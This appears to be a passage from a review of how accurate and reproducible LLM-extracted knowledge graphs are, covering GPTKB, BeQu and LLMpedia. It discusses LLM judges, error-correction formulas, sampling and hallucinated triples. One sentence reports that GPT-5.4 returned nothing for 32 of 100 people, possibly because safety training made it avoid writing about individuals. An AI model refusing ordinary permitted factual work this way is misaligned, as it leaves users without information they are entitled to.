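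The later paper gives no separate measurement for this estimate, and the simplest explanation is that it counts plausible triples as hallucinations. The original paper similarly counts only supported triples as correct when it calculates the cost per correct triple, dividing $3,500 by 33 million, about a third of the graph. That is a reasonable precaution in a cost estimate, but it does not show that the other two-thirds are false.

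The harsher figure could still be right. Hu and colleagues, who had seen far more of the output than any sample contains, also report that some entities in v1.1 had more than 100,000 triples, nearly all of them invented. But we can't confirm the figure from the four labels alone. Someone would have to check whether the plausible triples are true, and a random sample of 100 would be enough to estimate the share that are false to within about 10 percentage points.

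For v1.5, the automatic check labelled 75.5 percent of triples true, 5 percent plausible and 19.5 percent false. The true share is therefore between 75.5 and 80.5 percent, depending on how many of the plausible triples are true. The share of false triples rose from 7 percent with GPT-4o-mini to 19.5 percent with GPT-4.1, the model behind v1.5. This is probably because many triples of the kind that used to be labelled "plausible" are now labelled "false", since GPT-4.1 is much stronger and unlikely to make almost three times as many false statements. If so, the two figures for false triples are not comparable.

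BeQu's "neutral" is a more accurate name for much the same category. The judge must choose it when the passages don't settle whether a triple is true, or when some support the triple and others contradict it. Neutral triples count against precision just as contradicted ones do. Across all 20 models, 24.2 percent of the sampled triples were neutral and 11.5 percent were contradicted, so about two-thirds of the apparent shortfall in precision comes from triples without decisive evidence.

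Some triples judged neutral are true. One model placed Derozio Memorial College in Rajarhat, a locality of Kolkata, but the retrieved passages give its location only as Kolkata. They are consistent with the triple but don't entail it. In 19 percent of the neutral cases, the judge's written explanation noted that the passages did not explicitly state the fact. A contradiction is much stronger evidence of error than a neutral verdict. For example, one contradicted triple gives the cinematographer Robbie Ryan's birth year as 1977, while Wikipedia gives 1970.

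### How well do the judges perform?

Researchers often defend using a judge by pointing to results on older entailment tests. Hu and colleagues call entailment "generally considered solved" and cite a score of 92 percent on a standard dataset from 2015. That dataset consists of pairs of short sentences. Judging a knowledge graph requires combining several passages and interpreting undefined predicates, so the judge's accuracy needs to be tested on that task.

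For v1.5, the test consists of the two checks already mentioned. The automatic one covered 1,000 triples and found 75.5 percent true, and the manual one covered 100 and found 75 percent true. The match is encouraging, but it concerns totals, and a judge can get a total right while getting many individual triples wrong. Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello express this in a formula. If a judge accepts a share *s* of the true triples and a share *f* of the false ones, the accuracy it reports is

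*p* = *μs* + (1 − *μ*)*f*.

The judge lowers *p* when it rejects true triples and raises *p* when it accepts false ones, so the two kinds of error can cancel out. Marchesin and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B judge sports facts from the graph NELL, again without retrieved text. Its judgments gave an accuracy of 88 percent, close to the 91 percent that people had found, even though it accepted 57 percent of the false triples and rejected 9 percent of the true ones. The two errors nearly balanced because true triples were ten times as common as false ones.

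Giordano and Razniewski tested BeQu's judge more directly by comparing its labels with human labels case by case. They tried seven models and chose Gemma 4 26B partly because its agreement with people was among the highest, at 80 percent overall (84 percent on 100 precision cases and 75 percent on 100 recall cases). Gemma also agreed well with the other six models, with an average kappa of 0.721. (Kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.) But agreement between models is only another form of consistency, since all seven could misread the same passage.

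They also ran two controls using triples whose status they already knew or could assume. For the positive control, they submitted 7,479 triples from the Wikipedia articles in the corpus as if a model had produced them, and the judge accepted 91.5 percent. For the negative control, they took 3,065 such triples and replaced each object with one from another entity's triple with the same predicate, so that a person's birthplace, for instance, became someone else's. The judge accepted 2.2 percent of these.

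In the positive control, the judge accepted only 56.2 percent of triples from web pages, a much lower share than for triples from Wikipedia. Giordano and Razniewski attribute this mostly to retrieval, which did not always find the right passage, and to web triples that were noisy or off topic. A language model extracted the reference triples from the text, so some are wrong, and rejecting those is not an error. Even so, the gap suggests that the judge confirms claims found in Wikipedia much more reliably than claims found only on other websites.

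### Correcting for the judge's errors

If *s* and *f* are known, an evaluator can solve the formula for the true accuracy:

*μ* = (*p* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored a precision of 84.4 percent on BeQu. With the rates from the two controls, the corrected figure is

(0.844 − 0.022) / (0.915 − 0.022) = 0.92.

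By this calculation, the judge understated GPT-5.4's accuracy by almost 8 points, mainly because it failed to confirm true triples. But the calculation assumes that the judge treated GPT-5.4's triples the same way as the control triples, and there are reasons to doubt this.

Errors made by replacing a statement's object with another are easy to catch. If someone replaces Freud's birthplace with Everett, Massachusetts, the passages about Freud probably won't mention Everett. Real errors are often closer to the truth, such as a birth year that is off by one or a skyscraper with its wings at the wrong end. If the judge accepts 20 percent of GPT-5.4's real errors instead of 2.2 percent, the corrected accuracy is 90 percent, and it falls to 83 percent if the judge accepts half of them.

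The rate at which the judge accepts true triples is also uncertain. If the judge accepted only 85 percent of GPT-5.4's true triples, and still 2.2 percent of the false ones, the corrected accuracy would be 99 percent. With the 56.2 percent acceptance rate from the web control, the formula gives an impossible 152 percent, so GPT-5.4's true triples must be easier to confirm than the web triples were. The judge agreed with people on 84 percent of the precision cases, which also suggests that ordinary triples are harder to judge than the controls. However, some of the disagreements may have been between "neutral" and "contradicted", which would not affect precision.

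Other research supports the suspicion that artificial errors make a judge look more accurate than it is. In experiments by Marchesin and colleagues, all four models rejected a larger share of the false triples in FactBench, where the errors were planted, than in NELL or DBpedia, where the errors are real. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, rejected 77 percent of the false triples in FactBench and 43 percent in each of the other two datasets. These models worked without retrieved text, so the difference may not be the same size for BeQu.

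Gharsallah and colleagues tested subtler errors by taking 100 questions with known answers and producing five versions of each answer, from a faithful paraphrase to one with most of its facts altered. One mild version changed the date the Declaration of Independence was adopted from 4 July to 5 August 1776. A perfect judge's scores would fall steadily as the errors accumulated, giving a correlation of −1. Six models that scored each answer as a whole had correlations between −0.62 and −0.74, while a method that split the answer into single claims and checked each one reached −0.87. BeQu's judge already receives one claim at a time, so it is more like the claim-by-claim method, but neither study is enough to estimate its acceptance rate for subtle errors. The 92 percent figure illustrates how a correction works and should not replace the measured 84.4 percent.

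### Sampling error

A different sample of triples would have given a slightly different figure, even with a perfect judge. For a simple random sample of *n* triples in which a share *p* is true, the usual 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

For the automatic check of v1.5, with *p* = 0.755 and *n* = 1,000, the margin of error is 2.7 percentage points either way. For the manual check, with *p* = 0.75 and *n* = 100, it is 8.5 points. The manual result is therefore compatible with any accuracy from about 66 to 84 percent, and its close match with the automatic result is partly due to chance. The difference in the share of false triples, 19.5 percent in the automatic check and 14 percent in the manual one, could also be due to chance, since the margin on the manual figure is nearly 7 points.

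The size of the graph hardly affects the margin of error, so a sample of a thousand triples gives almost the same margin for a graph of one million as for one of 100 million. A larger sample would shrink the margin but would not correct a constant bias, such as that of a judge that is too strict or too lenient.

The formula above, the Wald interval, is unreliable when nearly all the triples are true or nearly all are false. If an evaluator checks 30 triples and finds them all true, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, even though some of the unchecked triples could be false. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy*, by Marchesin and Silvello, addresses this weakness in earlier evaluations. One remedy is the Wilson interval, which runs from 89 to 100 percent when all 30 triples are true.

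Marchesin and Silvello (2025) object to how people read such intervals. A 95 percent confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95 percent of repeated samples. Most readers wrongly take it to mean that the true value has a 95 percent chance of lying in this particular interval. Marchesin and Silvello recommend Bayesian credible intervals, which do have that meaning, given some assumption about which accuracies were likely beforehand. If all accuracies were equally likely, 75 true triples out of 100 give an interval of roughly 66 to 83 percent. This is almost the same as the confidence interval, and the practical gain is larger when accuracy is close to 0 or 100 percent.

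### Sampling triples or entities

The margin of error also assumes that every triple had the same chance of selection. BeQu instead draws an entity at random, with equal chances for all, and then draws one of that entity's triples. Giordano and Razniewski chose this method so that entities with many triples would not dominate the score.

Sampling by triple and sampling by entity first estimate different quantities. Suppose a graph has one famous entity with 50 triples, 40 of them true, and one obscure entity with 10 triples, 4 of them true. Sampling by triple estimates the share of all triples that are true, which is 44 out of 60, or 73 percent. This figure is the relevant one for a user who runs a query across the whole graph. Sampling by entity first estimates the average accuracy per entity, which is halfway between 80 and 40 percent, or 60 percent, and is more relevant to a user who looks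 up one entity at random.

Sampling by triple and sampling by entity first could give very different accuracy estimates for the first GPTKB, because some of its entities have more than 100,000 invented triples. Sampling by triple gives each of these at least 10,000 times the weight of an entity with 10 triples, while sampling by entity first weights them all equally. This is one reason that BeQu's 84.4 percent for GPT-5.4 and the 75.5 percent for GPTKB v1.5 are not directly comparable.

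Evaluators can sample entities first and still estimate the share of all triples that are true. In two-stage weighted cluster sampling, which Marchesin and Silvello treat as the best current method, an entity's chance of selection is proportional to its number of triples. The evaluator then checks a few triples, often three, for each selected entity and averages the results. In the example, the famous entity has five chances in six of selection and the obscure one has one in six, so the expected result is again 73 percent. This method saves work because a person who has identified an entity can check several statements about it.

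Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello further reduce the amount of human checking by using language models only to group entities before sampling. Four models predict which triples are true, and a program groups entities by the average of these predictions. People then check triples from every group in proportion to its size. Only their labels enter the estimate, so poor predictions make the evaluation longer but do not bias the result. For a margin of error of 5 percentage points, this method needed an average of 54 human-checked triples on NELL, compared with 116 for cluster sampling alone. On DBpedia, where the predictions were much less informative, it needed 195 instead of 224.

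## How many of the extracted statements are true?

Published checks of the three large GPTKB graphs found 31 percent of the triples true in the first, v1.1, and more than 90 percent in the latest, 2.0. Better models account for most of the rise from v1.1 to v1.5, but much of the rise from v1.5 to 2.0 comes from a change in how the triples were checked.

| Graph | Source of the facts | Check | True | Undecided | False |
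|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB v1.1 | GPT-4o-mini | automatic, 1,000 triples | 31% | 62% | 7% |
| GPTKB v1.5 | GPT-4.1 | automatic, 1,000 triples | 75.5% | 5% | 19.5% |
| GPTKB v1.5 | GPT-4.1 | by hand, 100 triples | 75% | 11% | 14% |
| GPTKB 2.0 | GPT-5.1 | automatic, 1,000 triples | 92.8% | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| GPTKB 2.0 | GPT-5.1 | by hand, 200 triples | 94.5% | 3.5% | 2% |

"Undecided" covers the labels "plausible" and "implausible", as well as triples that a human checker could not settle.

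### Early measurements

In 2023, Cohen and colleagues found that 82 to 92 percent of the triples in their small GPT-3 graphs were correct. They checked every triple by hand for 20 very well-known seeds, such as Aristotle and Canada. For 100 other seeds, they checked every triple one step from the seed and a fifth of those two steps away. A program checked the rest by searching Google for the subject and relation and looking for the object in the first 40 words of the results. This test is lenient because "Cambridge" can appear near Alan Turing's name without being his place of birth.

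Veseli, Razniewski and colleagues (2023) obtained much lower figures in *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT*. They drew statements at random from Wikidata, so most concerned obscure subjects, and asked three OpenAI models to supply the object of each statement. Averaged over the relations, 53 percent of GPT-3's answers were correct, compared with 49 percent of GPT-4's and 28 percent of ChatGPT's. Accuracy varied widely by relation, with GPT-4 right in 85 percent of its answers about people's native languages but only 5 percent of those about what larger thing something is part of.

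Veseli and colleagues then kept only the answers to which GPT-3 gave a high probability, with a separate cut-off for each relation. They estimated that GPT-3 could add 27 million such statements to Wikidata. Human annotators rated 800 of the new statements, and their ratings implied that about 90 percent of the 27 million were correct or likely. But about two-thirds of the 27 million give the language in which something is written, and language is often easy to guess. Veseli and colleagues suspect, for example, that GPT-3 often inferred a person's native language from the name. The annotators rated only 24 percent of the new statements about who owns something as correct or likely. An overall accuracy figure therefore depends heavily on which relations a graph contains.

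### From GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4.1

The first GPTKB had by far the lowest share of true triples. To see how much of this was due to the model, Hu and colleagues applied the same check to triples from two stronger models, using about 20,000 entities for each.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples confirmed on the web | 38% | 69% | 78% |
| Entities confirmed on the web | 80% | 95% | 98% |
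| Entities found in Wikidata | 78% | 83% | 88% |

The GPT-4o-mini column covers only the first five layers of the crawl, so it shows 38 percent rather than 31. Llama 3.1 70B judged the triples in all three columns, including its own, but only against web text. Hu and colleagues built the full graph with the weakest of the three models because they estimated that a full extraction from GPT-4o would cost about $825,000.

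GPT-4o-mini scored 42 percentage points higher on entities than on triples. It mostly named real things but wrote statements about them that the search results did not confirm. For GPT-4o, the gap was 20 points.

GPT-4.1, the source of v1.5, is roughly in GPT-4o's class, and its 75.5 percent is close to GPT-4o's 78 percent. The large improvement from v1.1 to v1.5 is therefore expected, given the change of model.

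### GPTKB 2.0 and the effect of descriptions

In the GPTKB 2.0 paper, one author checked 200 triples and judged 94.5 percent true and 2 percent false. A second author checked 100 of the same triples, agreed with the first on 90 and judged 90 percent true. A language model with web search labelled 92.8 percent of a larger sample true. One of the false triples gives unemployment as the main subject of *The Theory of Wages*, a book by the economist John Hicks.

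In these checks, the evaluators saw both the triple and the graph's one-sentence description of its subject. When Hu and colleagues had three models judge triples without the description, the models rated only 76 to 84 percent true. In a separate test with 100 entities, people who did not see the descriptions rated 83.5 percent of GPT-5.1's triples true.

Part of this difference is legitimate. A triple that gives Steven Spielberg as the director of *Munich* makes little sense to someone who thinks the subject is the city. But a language model also wrote the descriptions, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions may bias the judge. If a model invents a person and then describes that person, triples that match the description may look more credible than they should.

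The three judges that worked without descriptions also differed greatly in how often they called a triple false:

| Judge | Search phrases | True | Plausible | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | fixed | 79.9% | 0% | 19.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | its own | 76.2% | 19.2% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | its own | 83.9% | 11.7% | 1.4% |

The automatic check of v1.5 also used a Llama model, fixed search phrases and no descriptions. It found 75.5 percent of the triples true and 19.5 percent false, almost the same as Llama 4 Scout's figures for 2.0. GPT-5.1's triples may well be more accurate than GPT-4.1's, but the fall in the share of false triples from 19.5 to 0.5 percent is due more to differences between the judges than between the graphs. A range of roughly 80 to 95 percent is a safer estimate of 2.0's accuracy than any single figure.

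A graph with few false triples can still answer some queries badly. GPTKB 2.0 lists 30 members of the eurozone, although only 21 countries belong to it. Hu and colleagues attribute the excess to the difficulty of separating countries from their governments. When they identified entities by name alone, the same query returned 365 members.

### What the false triples look like

Ghosh and colleagues drew triples at random from GPTKB v1.5 and checked them by hand until they had 50 that they could not verify as correct. They sorted these by the part of the triple that caused the problem.

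| Problem | Triples | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | 32 | (Ohio's 7th congressional district, currentRepresentative, William McKinley) |
| Doubtful subject | 9 | a triple about "John Stewart (British Army officer, died 1811)" |
| Doubtful predicate | 9 | (Connections (TV series), hasMethod, tt0078588) |

McKinley did represent Ohio in Congress, but for the 17th district, and he died in 1901. Most of the other wrong objects also name something related to the right answer. These errors are harder to notice than random ones because the name looks familiar in context.

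Triples with doubtful subjects may still be true. Some subjects do not exist, but others are real people who have had little written about them or who share a name with others. Ghosh and colleagues put John Stewart and Chiara Ricciardone in this group because they are both obscure and ambiguous.

The string "tt0078588" identifies the series *Connections* in IMDb, an online film database, so the object does belong to the series and only the predicate is wrong. Ghosh and colleagues think such errors probably arose when the pipeline merged relation names with similar meanings. If so, GPT-4.1 produced a true statement and the processing made it false. A graph's accuracy therefore reflects the whole pipeline, not just the model.

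About a quarter of the triples in v1.5 failed verification, and 64 percent of the 50 examples of failed triples had wrong objects, so probably about 16 percent of all triples in the graph have a wrong object. This is close to the 14 percent that the manual check found false. Probably about 4 or 5 percent have a doubtful subject, and a similar share have a doubtful predicate.

Wrong objects are especially common when a model has to reverse a relation. Ghosh and colleagues took 100 marriages that the graph records for only one spouse and asked GPT-4.1 whom the other spouse married. It gave the expected name in 9 cases, no name in 13 and a wrong answer in the other 78.

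Giordano and Razniewski found a similar pattern among the contradicted triples in BeQu, the benchmark with a fixed body of evidence. Contradictions most often concern an entity's type and location, followed by dates, countries and film credits. One model called the Belgian photographer Marie-Françoise Plissart French, and another called the American politician Whitmell P. Martin British.

False triples can also support one another. In a preliminary test, GPT-5.4 attributed the Donald L. Conner House to the architect Bruce Goff and placed it in Norman, Oklahoma. The reference text contradicts both statements. But Goff taught in Norman, so the two false triples fit together, and a search for contradictions within the graph would not detect either error.

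### Accuracy by domain

In GPTKB v1.5, the accuracy of triples varied only moderately between domains:

| Subject area | Judged true | Judged false | Judged plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 75.7% | 17.5% | 6.8% |
| Persons | 74.2% | 19.3% | 6.5% |
| Politics | 72.7% | 27.3% | 0% |
| Organizations | 72.2% | 20.0% | 7.8% |
| Science | 70.6% | 23.8% | 5.6% |
| Business | 68.9% | 23.0% | 8.1% |
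| Sports | 67.5% | 24.1% | 8.4% |

Ghosh and colleagues suggest that business and sports do worst because their facts are often numerical and soon out of date. This explanation is reasonable, but the sample is too small to confirm it. The check covered about 1,000 triples. If these were split equally, each domain would have about 140 triples and a margin of error of 7 or 8 percentage points, almost as much as the difference between locations and sports.

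Their explanation for politics is weaker because the sample may have been tiny, since 8 true and 3 false triples out of 11 would give exactly these percentages. They suggest that the high share of false triples and the absence of plausible ones reflect the polarization of political debate.

BeQu gives a different ranking of domains. Giordano and Razniewski tested three models on 100 entities from each of ten domains, and all three scored lowest on persons when precision and recall were combined. DeepSeek V3.2's precision was 35 percent for persons and 66 percent for events. GPT-5.4's precision for persons was 82 percent, but it returned an empty list for 32 of the 100 people, which reduced its recall. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training made the model less likely to write about individuals. So no domain is reliably the most accurate across models and tests.

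### Accuracy for obscure subjects

A crawl reaches more obscure entities as it moves away from its seed, which may make its statements less accurate. Accuracy fell in v1.1, from 38 percent in the first five layers to 31 percent over all ten. In v1.5, Ghosh and colleagues checked 100 triples from each layer and found no significant decline, even though the share of entities that appear in Wikidata fell steadily and averaged only 43 percent.

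With 100 triples per layer, each layer's accuracy estimate has a margin of error of more than 8 points, so a slow decline could have gone unnoticed. The prompt may also partly explain why accuracy stayed level across layers, because it tells the model to return an empty list if it does not know the subject. If GPT-4.1 often did so for the most obscure entities, those that remained in the graph would be the ones it could write about.

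*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), a related project, found a steep decline. It had models write encyclopedia articles instead of triples, again starting from Vannevar Bush and following links to new subjects. GPT-5 Mini wrote about a million articles. For each sampled article, a smaller model, GPT-4.1 Nano, picked out up to ten claims and labelled them supported, refuted or undecidable based on the subject's Wikipedia article.

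| Links from the seed | Subjects with a Wikipedia article | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 92% | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 4 | 67% | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 5 | 55.5% | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% |
| 6 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |
| Random sample | 56.7% | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

The percentages of claims cover only subjects that have a Wikipedia article. For subjects without one, Saeed and Razniewski used pages from 133 selected websites, such as other encyclopedias, government sites and news agencies. They found usable pages for 311 of 433 such subjects. These pages supported 57.6 percent of the claims and refuted 0.6 percent.

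Saeed and Razniewski conclude that GPT-5 Mini does not assert more falsehoods about obscure subjects, and that the evidence does not cover what the model has stored about them. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a later paper presenting the project's website, takes the same view, describing the main failure as "silence, not error".

The data show that refutation becomes rare, but not how many of the unverifiable claims are true. A short Wikipedia article about a minor composer can neither support nor refute a claim about where she went to school. As the articles get shorter, both true and false claims become unverifiable, so the share of refuted claims can stay steady while the share of false ones rises. A model that invents details is also most likely to do so where little has been written.

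The choice of evidence may also explain why LLMpedia and GPTKB v1.5 differ. The check of v1.5 searched the web separately for each triple, using its subject and object, so it could find a page about an obscure detail. LLMpedia checked all the claims about a subject against the same few texts.

A third test, in BeQu, measures an entity's popularity by its number of Wikidata statements. Giordano and Razniewski compared 200 entities with fewer than 20 statements, 200 with 20 to 49, and 200 with 50 or more.

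| Model | Measure | Fewer than 20 | 20 to 49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 75.7% | 74.5% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Recall | 24.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 51.2% | 51.0% | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Recall | 26.4% | 27.7% | 36.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 51.1% | 53.3% | 54.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Recall | 7.5% | 5.9% | 8.1% |

Popularity raised GPT-5.4's recall much more than its precision. For a less popular subject, it apparently stated fewer of the known facts, but its statements were nearly as accurate. DeepSeek's precision, however, improved for the most popular entities. Even the least popular entities in BeQu have Wikipedia articles, so entities too obscure to have one remain untested.

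### Twenty models on the same entities

In September and October 2026, Giordano and Razniewski compared 20 models on 500 BeQu entities, using the prompt from the first GPTKB. The results show how widely models differ when the entities, prompt and judge are the same. Stronger models have since become available, so the best current models may do better. The table lists seven of the 20 models.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Triples per entity |
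|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 34.9% | 0.452 | 44.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.4% | 26.4% | 0.402 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 25.0% | 0.390 | 12.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 55.1% | 24.6% | 0.340 | 37.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.4% | 12.4% | 0.213 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 92.8% | 8.9% | 0.162 | 4.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.6% | 5.6% | 0.093 | 15.6 |

F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* in their harmonic mean,

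*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

which is high only if both are high. Gemma 3 4B had the lowest precision of the 20 models and GPT-5 Nano the highest. Apart from Gemini 3 Flash, every commercial model had higher precision than every model with downloadable weights, with the dividing line at about 73 percent.

No model's recall exceeded 35 percent, but the models do not necessarily lack the other 65 percent of the facts. The reference set has about 110 triples per entity, far more than the number suggested in the prompt for a less popular subject. The judge was also sometimes strict. It gave one model no credit for the reference triple identifying the Ramal de Braga in Portugal as a branch line, although the model had described it as a railway line and listed its connections and length.

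Newer models have improved mainly in recall. In a smaller test with 200 entities, Giordano and Razniewski compared nine OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.5. F1 rose from 0.135 to 0.443, though not steadily, while precision stayed between 75 and 88 percent. GPT-5.2 had the highest precision, at 87.7 percent, but its recall was only 13.5 percent, so its F1 was 0.234, down from GPT-5.1's 0.417.

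### High precision from saying little

Precision is the share of a model's statements that are supported, so a model can raise it by leaving out doubtful ones. GPT-5 Nano wrote about four triples per entity, and nearly all of them had support. Gemini 3 Flash wrote about 45, of which roughly 29 had support and 16 did not. Gemini's graph would contain more errors than GPT-5 Nano's, but also about seven times as many supported facts.

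The effect is clearest within a single model. Giordano and Razniewski ran Claude Opus 4.6 at three levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much text the model generates for itself before it answers. At low effort, it produced no triples for 90 of the 500 entities and averaged 11 triples per entity, with a precision of 85.3 percent. At high effort, it produced none for 15 entities and averaged about 23 per entity, with a precision of 76.9 percent. Recall rose from 17.2 to 30.6 percent. High effort added about 12 triples per entity, of which between 8 and 9 had support, so the precision of the added triples was about 70 percent, well below the 85.3 percent at low effort.

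Raising the reasoning effort from low to high made little difference for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but turning reasoning off may matter more. In BeQu's prompt tests, GPT-5.4 without reasoning had a precision of 71 percent with the standard GPTKB prompt, compared with 84 percent at medium effort in another experiment. Giordano and Razniewski warn against comparing absolute scores between these experiments, and they did not test this difference directly. In LLMpedia's basic setting, raising GPT-5 Mini's effort from minimal to low reduced the share of supported claims in the articles from 89.5 to 84.6 percent, which Saeed and Razniewski attribute to extra speculative detail.

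Restricting a model to a fixed vocabulary also raises precision but lowers recall. When Giordano and Razniewski limited GPT-5.4 to a list of predicates from Schema.org, a standard vocabulary for describing things on web pages, its precision rose from 71 to 84 percent, but its recall fell from about 25 to 12 percent, and it wrote 8 triples per entity instead of 25. Precision also rose for DeepSeek V3.2, from 57 to 75 percent, and for Llama 4 Scout, from 52 to 64 percent. The list probably raises precision because it keeps standard facts, such as dates and places, and excludes less common statements that models get wrong more often and that evaluators find harder to confirm.

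Asking for fewer facts also raises precision, though the effect is smaller and depends on the model. GPT-5.4's precision was 78 percent with the smallest suggested range (5 to 10 facts for popular subjects and 1 for others) and 71 to 73 percent with the larger ranges. DeepSeek's fell further, from 69 percent with the smallest range to between 49 and 55 percent with the larger ones.

Writing fewer triples does not guarantee higher precision, however. Gemma 3 4B wrote fewer than GPT-5.4 and was far less precise. Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern when choosing a model for GPTKB 2.0. GPT-5.1 wrote a median of 47 triples per entity, with 83.5 percent true. GPT-5 Nano wrote 8, with 86.5 percent true, but GPT-5 Mini wrote 33, with only 70.5 percent true. Writing fewer triples improves precision only if the model leaves out the ones that are more likely to be false.

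### Entities that do not exist

BeQu's main test uses only real entities, so its precision scores do not measure how a model responds to an invented name. Giordano and Razniewski tested this separately with 100 names of things that do not exist, some plausible (the Valdora Strait) and others absurd (the Milan Flying Public Transport System). The prompt instructs models to return an empty list for unknown subjects, so the correct number of triples is zero.

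| Model | Names with invented facts | Invented triples | Triples per such name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22 | 213 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 43 | 1,944 | 45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 91 | 617 | 7 |

Llama 4 Scout accepted invented names most often, but DeepSeek V3.2 produced by far the most false triples. When DeepSeek accepted an invented name, it wrote more about that name on average than it did about real entities in the main test.

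The names in a crawl come from the model itself, so an invented person can enter the queue and get an entry containing more invented objects. In the first GPTKB, Hu and colleagues found series of fictional characters whose names differed only in a number, such as "Officer K.I.T.T. XV" and "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI".

Later graphs seem to have fewer invented entities. Web searches failed to verify 17 percent of the entities in v1.1 and 11.3 percent (about 690,000) in v1.5. Human checkers could not verify 2 percent of the entities in 2.0, and 4.6 percent of those missing from Wikidata. The unverified entities include real but poorly documented things, and the checkers of 2.0 again had descriptions to help them, so the decline may be smaller than it looks.

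### Why a graph can score lower than its model

GPT-4.1 correctly answers 90.2 percent of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic subjects, but only about 75 percent of the triples in its graph passed the check. GPT-5 Mini's articles in LLMpedia likewise scored more than 21 points below its MMLU result. Ghosh and colleagues take the difference as a sign that common benchmarks overstate a model's factual accuracy. The gap has several causes, however, and some are unrelated to what the model has stored.

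One is the format. Each MMLU question has four options, so a model that guesses is right a quarter of the time. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is

*k* + (1 − *k*)/4.

A score of 90.2 percent then corresponds to a *k* of about 87 percent, so guessing explains only 3 of the 15 points. The options may also help a model recognize an answer it could not have produced without them.

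The choice of topics probably matters more. Test writers ask about well-documented topics they consider important, while a crawl prompts the model for dozens of facts about each of millions of entities. Someone who knows where Vannevar Bush was born may not be able to list 40 facts about him, or 10 about a village hotel. The prompt also suggests a minimum number of facts, which adds to the pressure to list many.

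The scoring also differs. Every MMLU question has a recorded answer, but a true triple counts against a graph's accuracy if the evaluator finds no evidence for it. The pipeline can also introduce errors, as it did with *Connections*, while MMLU answers don't go through any such processing.

Preset questions can also be harder than extraction. GPT-4 averaged only 49 percent in the test by Veseli and colleagues because they chose the facts at random from Wikidata. In an extraction, the model has no preset list of facts to cover, so it can state a politician's nationality and omit the name of her school. If a model tends to omit facts it would get wrong, its graph could be more accurate than its answers to random questions.

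Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* describes a benchmark that lets a model abstain. A grader marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If a model attempts 40 of 100 questions and gets 36 right, it has answered 36 percent of all the questions correctly, but 90 percent of those it attempted. Google, which developed the benchmark, combines the two figures in a harmonic mean, which here would be 51 percent. Epoch AI would report only the 36 percent. The precision of an extracted graph corresponds to the 90 percent, because it leaves out everything the model did not attempt to state.

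## How reproducible are extracted knowledge graphs?

Each accuracy figure for the large GPTKB graphs describes a single extraction, and repeating one would cost thousands of dollars. Giordano and Razniewski therefore measured reproducibility on small graphs, each limited to one of three topics: ancient Babylon, the American sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* and the DAX 40, a German stock market index. For each topic, they ran the same extraction ten times with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, in English and at temperature zero. The seeds were Hammurabi, the character Sheldon Cooper and the DAX 40 itself. All OpenAI calls for the study, including trial runs, cost about $80.

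Giordano and Razniewski used the GPTKB prompt, but told the model to return an empty list for any subject outside the topic, so a crawl can end by itself once it has no new entities on the topic to ask about. They compared the raw output of these crawls, without the later step that merges different names for the same relation, class or person.

### Measuring the overlap between runs

Giordano and Razniewski explain their four measures with an example in which one run produces three entities (Hammurabi, Marduk Temple and Nebuchadnezzar) and another produces two (Hammurabi and Temple of Marduk).

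The first is yield, the number of items a run produces. They measure its variation by dividing the standard deviation, 0.5, by the mean, 2.5, which gives 20 percent.

The second is Jaccard similarity, the number of items that two sets *A* and *B* share, divided by the number of different items in both together:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

The two runs share one name, Hammurabi, out of four different names, so *J* is 0.25. This measure treats Marduk Temple and Temple of Marduk as different entities.

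The other two measures allow for differences in wording. They use embeddings, lists of numbers that a small language model assigns to names so that names with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction. For each name in one run, a program finds the most similar name in the other run. The third measure averages these best similarities in both directions, which gives 0.83 for the example. The fourth measure is the share of names with a close match, meaning a similarity of at least 0.95, in the other run. Two of the three names in the first run have a close match in the second, and both names in the second have one in the first, so the average is 83.3 percent.

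### Ten identical runs

The ten runs on each topic produced graphs of similar size, but with considerably different contents.

| Topic | Entities per run | Variation in yield | Jaccard similarity | Average best similarity | Close matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient Babylon | 1,670 | 12% | 0.33 | 0.89 | 58.3% |
| *The Big Bang Theory* | 163 | 18% | 0.41 | 0.86 | 61.3% |
| DAX 40 | 274 | 13% | 0.51 | 0.89 | 69.0% |

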